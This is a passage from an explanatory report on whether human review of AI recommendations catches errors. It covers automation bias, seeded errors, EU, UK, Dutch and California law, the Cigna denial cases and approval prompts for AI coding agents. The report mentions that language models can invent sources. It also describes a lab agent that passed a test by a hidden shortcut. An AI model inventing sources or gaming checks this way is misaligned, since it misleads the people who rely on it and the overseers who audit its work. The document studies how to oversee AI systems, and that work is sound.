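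Links to source documents share this weakness, but they make the AI's claims easier to check. Welzel and Vincent describe another result by Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources encouraged reliance on right answers and discouraged it on wrong ones. Welzel and Vincent also warn that language models can invent sources. A benefits office can largely prevent this by having each link open a page in its own archive, so that a link to a payslip that doesn't exist won't open.

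### Feedback and incentives

Physicians in the heart-sound trial received no correct answers to learn from, and Berger and colleagues' reanalysis tentatively suggests that such feedback matters.

Feedback alone won't solve the problem. In a commentary, Shimabukuro (2026) describes an experiment in which financial incentives raised the share of faulty AI answers that people overrode from 20.0% to 42.3%. Even with both incentives and feedback, people still followed most of the bad advice, and their accuracy was 44 percentage points lower when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

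The benefits office would also struggle to provide good feedback from its ordinary work, because appeals take a long time and concern only refusals. Asking experienced staff to re-decide a random sample of files can provide faster and more balanced feedback. But if the AI makes only four errors in 1,000 files, the sample will contain very few errors to learn from.

### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a known error that an organisation places among real cases to measure and exercise its reviewers' attention. Airport security uses this method because a screener may search bags for years without seeing a bomb, so real bombs are too rare to test whether the screener would spot one.

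Airports deal with this through *threat image projection*. While a screener examines X-ray images of real bags, the software occasionally inserts the image of a gun, a knife or a bomb. If the screener flags the bag, a message reveals that the threat was artificial, and the screener checks the bag again without it. If the screener lets the bag through, the software reveals the missed item. This gives screeners immediate feedback and lets the airport measure each screener's catch rate. It also makes threats appear more often, which should help because people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare.

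A benefits office could do the same with wrong recommendations. If its AI makes four errors in 1,000 files, planting one error a day among each caseworker's files would raise the number of errors they see from about one a week to six, and add only 2% to the number of files. After 20 working days, each caseworker would have seen 20 planted errors, which is too few to judge an individual. Someone who caught ten of them could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 27% to 73%. The office's 20 caseworkers would have seen 400 planted errors between them, enough to estimate their overall catch rate to within about five percentage points.

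The office would have to be more careful than the airport, because a planted refusal that a caseworker approves could stop someone's rent, whereas an inserted gun is only an image that the software removes. The planted files should therefore belong to fictional claimants or be altered copies of old files, and the software must prevent any letters about them from going out. Planted errors also can't be used to measure how often caseworkers reject correct recommendations. For that, the office needs to mix in some files where it already knows the AI is right.

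Seeding can fail if staff learn to recognise the planted files, for example because the fictional claimants never have a phone number. The catch rate will then look excellent while real errors get through. The office can also plant only errors that it has already found or that someone has imagined, so caseworkers might catch every misread payslip and still miss a fault that nobody has thought of. The experiments on rare targets give good reason to expect seeding to keep people alert, but they used simple images, so its effect on reviewers of written AI recommendations is uncertain.

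### The designs compared

| Design | Best evidence | Cost in time | Known failure or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | With forcing designs, people corrected 27% of wrong suggestions, against 8% without (Buçinca and colleagues) | A full decision on every case | Did not help physicians with a failing AI (Schlicker and colleagues) |
| Delaying the advice | Did about as well as deciding first in the same experiment | 30 seconds a case, or about 8 hours per 1,000 files | People can wait without thinking |
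| Questions about the AI's plan | Asking about assumptions beat asking "what if" (Ghosh and colleagues) | A question or two per plan | No clear gain over a "Proceed" button |
| Flags without a recommended action | A biased AI's flags left decisions unbiased | Little, if the reviewer would read the case anyway | A mistaken flag could still mislead |
| Ratings by other AI models | Physicians scored 7.6 points higher, with a benchmark figure also shown | Seconds | Offers no warning if the other models miss the error |
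| Uncertainty displays | Worded doubt reduced over-reliance (Welzel and Vincent) | Seconds | A percentage added nothing to an explanation; confident errors get less scrutiny |
| Explanations | Helped when checking was easier than solving, in five studies | As long as the check takes | Can increase trust in wrong answers |
| Links to sources | Discouraged reliance on wrong answers but not on right ones | Opening and reading the document | Invented sources; evidence the AI left out |
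| Feedback on outcomes | Tentative, from comparisons between studies | Someone has to establish the right answer | Appeals are slow and cover only refusals |
| Seeded errors | Long use in airports, and experiments on rare targets | About 2% more files at one a day | Tests only the errors that somebody thought to plant |

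## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

The law mostly requires that a reviewer have the authority and competence to change a decision, and it lets the organisation design the review. None of the main rules in the EU, the UK or California sets a minimum share of wrong recommendations that reviewers must catch, so an organisation can comply without knowing how many its reviewers catch.

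### Why nominal review matters legally

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. The person must be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human step in.

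Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer. If a caseworker in the benefits office really decides each claim, Article 22 doesn't apply and the office needs no exception. If clicking to approve the software's recommendation counted as deciding, the office could keep using the software as before and drop the safeguards. Claimants would then be worse off than under openly automated decisions, because they would lose the right to have a person reconsider the decision without having had a real review to begin with.

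European regulators tried to prevent this in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, quotes their test in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how much humans are involved, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment (a document setting out a system's risks to people).

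Human review therefore has two legal roles, which are easy to confuse because the words for them are so similar. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, uses "human involvement" for a person's part in making a decision and "human intervention" for a review that someone can request after an automated one. A caseworker who reads the file before the refusal letter goes out is involved, while one who reopens the file when the claimant objects is intervening. (The Dutch regulator uses "intervention" for both.)

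### When a score counts as the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice considered a situation where a person makes the final decision but relies heavily on a machine's answer. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and sent the scores to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known as OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and told her roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

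The Court of Justice rejected this argument and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Accepting the argument would have left a large gap in Article 22, because SCHUFA could have said that it decided nothing, and the lender couldn't have explained a score whose calculation it had never seen. The Court of Justice also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

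The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having somebody else sign the refusal. It is less clear how it applies to the benefits office, where the software and the caseworker belong to the same organisation. There, a court would more naturally ask whether the caseworker's involvement is meaningful, and it couldn't answer that from the rate of agreement. The AI is right on 960 of 1,000 files, so a perfect caseworker would agree with it 96% of the time, while one who clicked "approve" without reading would agree 100% of the time. To tell them apart, a court would need to know what the caseworker did with the 40 files the AI got wrong.

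Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026, national governments were discussing a draft compromise that seemed to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

### The EU AI Act

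The AI Act adds duties for whoever builds or uses a "high-risk" system, a category that includes many systems for hiring, credit and public benefits. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
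- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 of the EU AI Act separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 is one of the few legal provisions that mention automation bias by name, but it only requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Awareness is a weak protection, since planted errors still misled the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial. Article 14's list also concerns knowledge of the system rather than of the case. A caseworker could understand the software's limits perfectly without ever seeing the claimant's payslip. The GDPR guidelines would help here because they refer to all the relevant data.

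Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each person alone would accept 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 9%, but if the second person simply follows the first, the figure stays at 30%. The word "separately" should rule out a joint check, but Article 14 doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first one's answer. This can matter a lot in practice, as nearly all the nurses' double checks that Westbrook and colleagues observed satisfied the hospital's rule without being independent. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match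 can do great harm.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment of 8 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but developers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that already has its software may therefore have more than three and a half years left to comply. The amendment also weakened a general duty on organisations to ensure that staff understand AI, and now requires them to take measures to support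 that understanding.

### The UK, the Netherlands and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 22A to the UK GDPR, under which a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act's data protection provisions are now in force. UK law generally allows solely automated decisions with safeguards, though the limits are tighter for sensitive data. An employer whose review turns out to be nominal has therefore usually failed to provide safeguards rather than made a forbidden decision.

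ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies the definition to recruitment. The ICO found that software was often making the decisions in practice. Most of the employers it examined believed that their software only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose who advanced. In the ICO's example, a manager sees every applicant's answers and a red, amber or green score, and has been trained to review them all. The manager reads the green applications carefully, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before clicking a button to reject them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated.

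So one hiring round can include both real and nominal review. A manager may carefully compare the applicants the software marked green but only glance at those it marked red. Good applicants wrongly marked red are then the least likely to get a real review, although they need it most. The ICO also rejects the argument that the people who designed the scoring provide the human involvement, because they designed it before anyone applied. When the ICO published these findings, its wider guidance on automated decisions was still a draft.

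The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, goes into more detail on reviewers' working conditions. Its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announces the final guidance, published in July 2025. The consultation version, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot consider facts the algorithm left out. For example, software might flag a warehouse worker for starting late when the worker had a dentist's appointment. The regulator sets no minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it warns that daily targets can leave reviewers too little time.

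It also distinguishes formal authority from the freedom to use it. When Poland's employment service introduced software that profiled jobseekers, staff could correct the profiles, but the system recorded every change. A trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely departed from the software's result. The document also mentions an Austrian court ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they don't adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

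California's regulations on automated decision-making technology cover businesses but not government agencies, so they would not apply to a public benefits office. The California Privacy Protection Agency finalised them in September 2025, and businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions about finance, housing, education, work or healthcare. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. When the regulations apply, people can generally opt out, though a business can often offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead.

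Most of the UK and Dutch entries in this table come from guidance, as does the GDPR test. The AI Act's requirements will be binding once they apply.

| | GDPR and EU guidelines | AI Act | UK | Netherlands | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To change the decision | To override the output or stop the system | To alter the decision before it takes effect | To overrule, without punishment for a mistake | To make or change the decision |
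| Competence | To change the decision | Competence and training | Competence and suitable qualifications | Knowledge of the task and of how the algorithm works | Ability to interpret and use the output |
| Information | All relevant data | The system's limits and how to read its output | Enough to weigh up each case | All relevant data, with room to ask for more | The output and other relevant information |
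| Time | Not specified | Not specified | A manageable caseload | Enough for the decision, with no fixed minimum | Not specified |
| Independence | More than a token gesture | Two separate checks, for remote biometric identification | Independent reviewers with influence over senior managers | Suggests some decisions made without the algorithm | The reviewer's own analysis |
| Proof | A record of human involvement | Logs kept for at least six months | A log of overrides and the reasons for them | Suggests tracking overrides and planting errors | No set test of the review |

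"Independence" means different things in different entries of the table. The UK entry, from the audit guidance in ICO's *Human review*, concerns the reviewer's standing in the organisation, which protects their freedom to disagree. But even a senior reviewer can still anchor on the AI's answer. The Dutch suggestion addresses anchoring directly by comparing the reviewer's own decisions with the algorithm's. None of these rules requires anyone to check whether reviewers and the AI make the same mistakes.

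### Why no rule sets a catch rate

The closest thing to a rule on how many errors reviewers must catch is voluntary guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests that these institutions measure how often reviewers detect errors and override the system. It also suggests limiting each reviewer's workload, planting anomalies, and auditing a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%. The checklist sets no minimum score for reviewers, and the EDPS states that it isn't a formal test of compliance.

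One reason for the gap, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), is that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but testing whether caseworkers would notice a misread payslip requires someone to prepare many files with known answers.

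The office's caseworkers could also easily meet a minimum catch rate by overriding every recommendation, but they would then overturn all 960 of the day's correct recommendations along with the 40 wrong ones. A sensible legal standard would therefore also have to limit the rate at which reviewers reject correct recommendations, and figures that suit a cancer scan would hardly suit a small loan. Legislators could avoid choosing figures by requiring organisations to measure and publish both rates.

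### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies can do harm. Green surveyed 41 of them and found that they all depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, which the policymakers had not established. The evidence suggested that people lack this ability, so the policies would give little protection. People follow wrong advice and override right advice, and neither training nor explanations reliably prevent this.

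The harm comes from the reassurance that human review provides. An agency might hesitate to buy benefits software that wrongly refuses claims, but the promise that a caseworker will check every refusal makes the purchase look responsible. Wrongful refusals still get through, and when one becomes public, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who approved it. The Dutch regulator reports a similar warning by Green and another researcher, Ben Wagner, in 2024.

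Later evidence mostly supports the first step of the argument. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, for example, professionals followed fair and unfair systems equally often. But "unable" is too strong in general, because some designs seem to help, such as showing physicians other AI models' ratings of each recommendation. Reviewers' effectiveness seems to depend heavily on the task and the design, so an agency can't assume its own reviewers are effective.

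Green would instead put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. The benefits office might test its caseworkers on old claims with known answers. If they caught 20 of 40 wrong recommendations but overturned 30 of 960 right ones, they would add more errors than they removed, and the office couldn't present their review as a safeguard for accuracy. It would have to redesign the review or justify using the software without it.

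The best reply is that evidence about a whole system can't help someone whose case the system gets wrong. Even if the office proved its software and staff made very few errors, a claimant refused for missing a deadline while in hospital would still need someone who could hear the explanation and reverse the refusal. Rules on human review give that claimant a remedy. Public approval can also become a formality, with a long report that few people read and test results that go out of date at the next software update. The AI Act doesn't rely on reviewers alone either, since Article 14 treats oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after developers have met the Act's other requirements.

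This is a good reason to keep a right to human review, but it doesn't answer Green's demand for evidence. The claimant in hospital needs a reviewer who can change the decision after an objection, which is different from a caseworker who is supposed to catch errors in 50 files a day. An agency that cites the caseworker as its reason for trusting the software should have to show that the caseworker catches errors. Only the agency can readily test this, because it has all the files and each claimant sees only one.

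## How should an organisation run human review?

An organisation should work out how long a proper check takes, then either employ enough people to do it or review fewer cases. In the benefits office, checking 1,000 files a day at six minutes each would take 100 hours, which requires about 15 reviewers working seven hours each. A single reviewer would have 25 seconds a file, and the 20 caseworkers in earlier examples would have about eight minutes.

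Whoever sets the number of reviewers largely decides whether review can catch errors, however careful the reviewers are, because that number limits the time they can spend on each claim. A reviewer with six minutes can open the payslip that the AI cites, read the claimant's letter and look for an exception to the rule. Deciding the claim from scratch would take 15 minutes. If reviewers have only 25 seconds, they can read the recommendation and perhaps glance at one document.

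A lone reviewer could still check 70 files a day properly, but the office would have to admit that nobody had checked the other 930. That is probably better than having the reviewer glance at all 1,000. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* warns that making staff approve hundreds of low-risk recommendations can add a lot of work for little protection, while giving everyone the sense that someone has managed the risk.

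Even 15 reviewers have little slack, since together they can check 1,050 files a day. If claims rise to 1,100 a day, the backlog grows by 50 files a day and reaches 1,000 after 20 working days. Reviewers could clear it most quickly by no longer checking each file properly.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, a large US health insurer, rejected some claims. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's software, PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), compared each test or treatment with the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds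 each. That is about 100 hours, the same time the benefits office would need for a single day's files.

The savings depended on this speed. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, which is less than the executives' estimate of what an ordinary denial could cost.

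Cigna rejects this account. It says PxDx is simple sorting technology that matches codes without AI, covers about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. The check comes after treatment, and the patient's doctor can appeal or resubmit the claim with a different code. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that gives both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the codes, the coverage policy and other basic information.

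If PxDx only matches codes, the case is evidence about human review rather than about AI. The 94% figure concerns claims the software paid automatically, so it doesn't show how doctors reviewed the rest. A person could confirm in a few seconds that two codes don't match, but that check wouldn't reveal that the patient's doctor had entered the wrong code or that something in the patient's file justified the test. Appeals would correct few of these mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

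The litigation hasn't settled whether the reviews were adequate. In March 2025, the federal judge in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* dismissed one of the three claims and half of the plaintiffs, but allowed the claims for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in members' interests) to proceed. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and the lawyers were still questioning witnesses. Under the timetable they proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can be a class action. The trial date is 30 November 2027.

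### A thousand targets in a day

Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war, which began on 28 February 2026. That pace alone doesn't prove that human review was nominal. Reviewing 1,000 targets for six minutes each would take 100 hours of work, which four or five people on duty around the clock could do. At three hours each, it would take 125 people on duty at any time. To judge the review, we would need to know how many people checked the targets, how long they had and what they could see.

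AI's role in a strike on a primary school in Minab is disputed. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

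Petraeus and the officials could both be right, because a person can make the final decision using the same outdated intelligence the software used. More review time would then have helped only if the reviewer also had newer evidence. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that the US military command for the region has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. If outdated intelligence was the cause, these checks will help only if they use newer intelligence.

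### Roles, evidence and training

Ghanem separates three human roles that organisations often merge. An *operator* approves or performs individual actions. A *supervisor* monitors the whole system, audits samples and can stop it. An *accountable owner* sets the policy, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the results. In the benefits office, these could be a caseworker, a team leader and a named senior manager. The manager should not belong to the team that runs the software, because that team may be reluctant to admit that the software is failing. Ghanem would not count an operator as oversight if they lack the competence, information or time to judge.

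Gaube and colleagues ask separately whether the reviewer has the right evidence, notices it and interprets it correctly. A payslip may be in another department's database, where the caseworker can't open it, or on page 60 of the file, where the caseworker overlooks it. Or the caseworker may find it and mistake a one-off bonus for regular pay. The office would need to provide access in the first case, reorganise the file in the second and train the caseworker in the third.

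Training should include practice at deciding claims without the AI as well as lessons on how the software fails, since a 20-hour course on AI did not protect the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial. That practice also has to continue after the course. If each reviewer spent one day in ten deciding files unaided, the office would need about 17 reviewers instead of 15. Together they would decide about 47 files a day without the AI, which would also give the office fresh evidence of how often the AI is wrong. Rotating reviewers through appeals would show them which refusals were mistakes and make the job less monotonous.

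### Stopping, escalating and disagreeing

Every caseworker should be able to hold a letter, but stopping all refusals requires evidence from more than one caseworker's cases. A team leader who hears about misread payslips from six caseworkers in a morning has good reason to pause the software. The office therefore needs a quick way to report a suspected pattern, and someone on duty with the authority to act on it. If the letters go out at six in the evening, a pause that starts the next morning is too late for that day's claimants. Ghanem recommends drills that measure how long it takes to stop the system.

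Escalation, which means passing a case to someone better placed to decide it, needs staff too. If caseworkers escalate 50 files a day and each file takes a senior colleague 20 minutes, that adds nearly 17 hours of work a day, which would require between two and three more people. Without them, difficult files will pile up, and caseworkers may start guessing instead of escalating. They may also guess if an escalated file doesn't count towards their daily total.

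A second reviewer is worth paying for when a decision could do serious harm, such as a refusal that might leave someone homeless, provided that the second person doesn't see the first one's answer. But two reviewers may each rely on the other to catch errors. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system and found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between its two official overseers. The office could give its reviewers separate tasks, with one checking earnings and the other looking for reasons to excuse a missed deadline. That makes it clear who should have caught an error, but it means only one person checks each part of the file.

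To avoid making overrides harder than approvals, the office could ask for one short reason either way.

Targets can also discourage disagreement. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, who reviewed recommendations from Cigna's nurses until 2022. Day said she caught serious errors, including one nurse listing a newborn's mother as the patient and another recommending that Cigna refuse a neck scan when the injury was to the hip. But she worked more slowly than most of her colleagues. In October 2020, Cigna put her on a plan that required a "productivity level" of at least 70% and warned that she could lose her job if she failed.

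The reporters could reproduce most doctors' scores by multiplying the number of cases by the minutes Cigna allotted to each, then dividing by the time worked. Cigna's dashboard allotted four minutes to a request for advance approval of treatment. By this formula, a doctor who worked without a break but spent six minutes on each request would score 67%, below Day's target.

Cigna disputes much of this. It called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it forbids doctors to rubber-stamp nurses' recommendations. It said the dashboard was mainly for planning staff numbers, though managers might use it to discuss an unusually low figure. Day said she asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell her. With that figure, she and her managers could have checked whether the extra minutes were preventing mistakes.

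### How can an organisation tell whether review works?

The override rate is easy to collect because the software records every override, but it reveals little on its own. Imagine three caseworkers who each review the same 1,000 files, 40 of which have a wrong recommendation. All three override 4% of the recommendations:

| | Wrong recommendations caught | Right recommendations overturned | Errors left |
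|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only the wrong ones | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Is right in half of the overrides | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Overrides at random | About 2 | About 38 | About 77 |

An office that knows the AI's error rate can at least use the override rate to set an upper limit on the share of errors its reviewers catch. If the AI is wrong on 4% of files and a caseworker overrides only 1%, the caseworker can't have caught more than a quarter of the errors. Ghanem concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This is fair over a few weeks but not over a single day, because at a 4% error rate a caseworker who reviews 50 files a day will see no wrong recommendations on about one day in eight.

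The catch rate on seeded errors is more informative than review time, which is useful mainly for revealing checks that were too short to be real. A long review time proves less, since the caseworker may have left the file open during lunch. An average can also hide the short checks. Reviewers who spend 20 seconds on each of 800 files and almost half an hour on each of the other 200 average six minutes a file. The median, the middle value when all the review times are ranked, would be 20 seconds.

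The office should also audit files where the reviewer agreed with the AI, because those files contain every AI error the reviewer missed. In the earlier example, caseworkers caught 20 of the AI's 40 errors and overturned 30 right recommendations. An audit of only their 50 overrides would find the 30 mistakes and miss the 20 wrong recommendations among the 950 that caseworkers accepted, which might lead managers to discourage overriding. The auditor should decide each file before seeing the AI's or the reviewer's answer, or the audit may repeat the reviewer's mistake.

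Ghanem (July 2026) lists conditions for effective review, with a way to check each:

| Condition | What it requires | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Reviewers can do the task unaided and regularly practise it | Unaided catch rate on seeded errors |
| Time | Reviewers have longer than a competent person needs | Median review time against time available; length of the queue |
| Information | Reviewers have the evidence, its origin, the AI's uncertainty and the limits on what it may do | Audit of decision records for missing fields |
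| Judgement before verdict | Reviewers record an answer before seeing the AI's | Share of decisions with a prior answer; rate of disagreement |
| Vigilance | Reviewers encounter seeded errors and varying reliability | Catch rate on seeded errors over time; override rate against the AI's error rate |
| Organisational independence | Reviewers and the accountable owner are outside the team that builds or runs the AI | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
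| Halt authority | Someone can stop the system before it does harm | Time to halt in drills |

Ghanem wrote the list for software security and did not test it in an experiment, but most of it applies to other kinds of review. The list's main gap is that it has no direct count of correct recommendations that reviewers overturn. The caseworker who overrides at random would have a normal override rate, so the office should audit overrides as well as agreements. The list also has no indicator of whether people can disagree safely. The office could check whether reviewers who often override or escalate get worse appraisals than equally accurate colleagues.

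### Right answers from wrong methods

All of these measures depend on knowing the right answer, but an AI can reach a right answer by a bad method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the test, and the team discovered the shortcut only when it went through the agent's steps.

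The benefits office could have the same problem. If its software reads the wrong month's payslip but the claimant earns the same every month, the recommendation will be right and an audit of results will find nothing. The same fault can make the recommendation wrong when a claimant's hours change and their pay changes with them.

Passi and Singh call this kind of retrospective check *post-hoc auditing*. It can be laborious even when the records are complete. In a study they cite, a system of five AI agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

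*Real-time monitoring* means watching for trouble while the agent works. The laboratory's lead researcher did this with a simple plot of a fly's leg movements. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lines for the two sides should rise and fall in opposition. Any other pattern means the analysis has gone wrong. The plot would not reveal every mistake. If the agent miscounted the video frames by one, all its labels would be slightly out of place, but the plot could still look normal.

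People can also prevent some failures by *steering* the agent, or setting its instructions and limits before it starts. The laboratory's team debated how much of the scientific method to include in the instructions. If they include too little, the agent has to guess what the scientists want, but if they include too much, the scientists have done a large part of the work themselves.

Passi and Singh argue that all three practices depend on four components: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three. A caseworker who doesn't know that the software ignores hospital letters won't know when to press the "stop" button. In the agent systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly emphasised intervention and sometimes control, partly because adding a confirmation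 prompt is easier than giving a usable account of what an agent has done.

This evidence is detailed but comes from one laboratory, so it can't show how common such failures are. The leg-movement plot shows how a specialist can choose one revealing sign to check. Because the team examined its agents' work after they had run, the plot doesn't show whether anyone could have stepped in during a run.

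### Who takes the blame?

Cigna's denial letters carried the name of a company doctor. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month, according to ProPublica, but the result depended mostly on the list of accepted diagnoses and a process that let doctors sign in bulk. The doctor therefore risks becoming what Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) calls a moral crumple zone. The doctor would take the blame and protect the company and its system, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside.

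A doctor who signs without looking bears some blame, but punishing that doctor would leave the list, the bulk approvals and the pressure to work quickly in place for the next doctor.

Passi and Singh propose dividing responsibility between the companies that build AI agents and the organisations that deploy them. Builders would let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, and would provide clear controls for limiting what the agent does. Organisations would give reviewers time, training and authority, and decide in advance what counts as an incident and who can demand an independent investigation. They would also make access to the relevant logs a condition of adopting the system, so that they don't depend on the vendor's goodwill after something goes wrong.

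In the benefits office, the vendor would answer for software that misreads payslips, and the manager would answer for giving a reviewer 25 seconds a file. A caseworker would answer for approving the refusal without looking if they had six minutes, the right payslip on the screen and the authority to override.

When responsibility is shared, the vendor may blame the office's settings and the office may blame the software, leaving nobody responsible. Naming one person for each duty makes this harder, although some failures will still have several causes. The claimant should not have to wait for the vendor and the office to agree on those causes. The accountable owner can reverse the refusal and pay what the office owes before working out who was at fault.

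## Can people approve every action an AI agent takes?

People can answer every approval prompt, but little evidence suggests that they can review every action well. In one test, 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands that an AI agent appeared to request.

### Why agents ask so often

The benefits software makes one recommendation per claim, whereas an AI agent makes many small decisions to produce one result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. A language model does the planning. A surrounding program, called the *harness*, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it.

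Suppose a programmer at the benefits office asks a coding agent to find out why the software reads the wrong month's payslip. The agent might search the code, open six files, edit one, run the tests, read the error message and edit the file again. A session can run to hundreds of rounds, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). If 200 actions needed approval and each proper check took 30 seconds, the checks would take the programmer 100 minutes, perhaps longer than fixing the fault by hand.

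### One prompt, from request to click

Zhong and colleagues reproduce an approval prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user only wanted to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file called foo, in the folder above the project. The model wrote a short script that would first check that the file existed, and print an error and stop if it didn't. The script would then change the word with the command `sed -i` and search for both words to show the result, with an extra instruction so that an empty search wouldn't count as a failure. The harness displayed the whole script and asked the user whether to run it.

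To answer properly, the user had to find the one command that would change a file and work out which file. The user could also approve the script and tell Codex not to ask again about `sed -i`. That would save clicks later but also let the agent edit other files the same way. Permission for this exact script would be safer but nearly useless, because the agent will probably never write the same script again.

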